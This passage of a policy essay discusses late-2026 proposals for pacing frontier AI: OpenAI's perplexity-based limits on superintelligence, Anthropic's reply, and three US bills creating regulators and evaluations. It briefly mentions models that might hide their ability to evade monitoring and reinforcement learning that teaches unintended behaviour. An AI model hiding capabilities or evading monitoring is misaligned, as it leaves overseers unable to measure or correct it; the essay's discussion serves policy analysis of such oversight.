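Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Amodei's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver must stop, while Amodei's offer amounts to slowing down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add only 12 weeks.

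His comparison is persuasive about how long the wait would be, but it does not show that stopping is the only safe choice. A driver who can see ten metres ahead might be safe at walking pace. The disagreement is about whether researchers can foresee danger at all, and whether they would recognise it in time to stop.

### A limit on how well models predict text

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies preserve human control by agreeing on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond control if people could not understand it. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.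 The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that publishing the company's figures gave competitors a clearer view of its progress.

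A limit on perplexity has an advantage over the MIRI treaty's limits on computing power, which become looser as algorithms improve. The perplexity limit applies to the result of pretraining, so a developer with a better algorithm would reach the same limit sooner.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the scores he used on a general capability scale. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and its o3 model scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing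 the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that companies could evade the limit with little effort by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A company that reached the limit would probably also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

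Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the frontier would otherwise gain 20 points in a year, it might still gain about 10 under the limit. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, especially if a limit gave them a reason to focus on other kinds of training.

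Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but a company would need good tests for each, and a model might hide its ability to evade monitoring. Neither proposal converts its measurements into a probability of extinction. The 1996 pesticide law could use a risk limit of about one in a million because toxicologists had a rough method for estimating risk from dose. AI researchers have no similar method for turning a perplexity of 8 into a level of risk.

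### Three bills in Congress

OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't. Legislation could provide enforcement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

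| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, tested before internal or external use |

The MONITOR Act resembles the general rule for food additives, which requires a company to get approval before selling a new substance. But checking models only at release would miss internal use, and a company can use a powerful model internally for months to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and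 colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Amodei supports keeping existing liability law alongside new regulation. Liability can encourage companies to prevent accidents that survivors could sue over, but it adds little deterrence against extinction, because no courts would remain to award damages.

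All three bills accept some risk and rely on officials to decide when it is too high. This avoids the permanent halt that a zero-risk standard would cause, but it exposes the decision to the same political pressure that affected the FDA's rulings on food dyes. Another weakness is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for several new generations of models to appear. But the Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.
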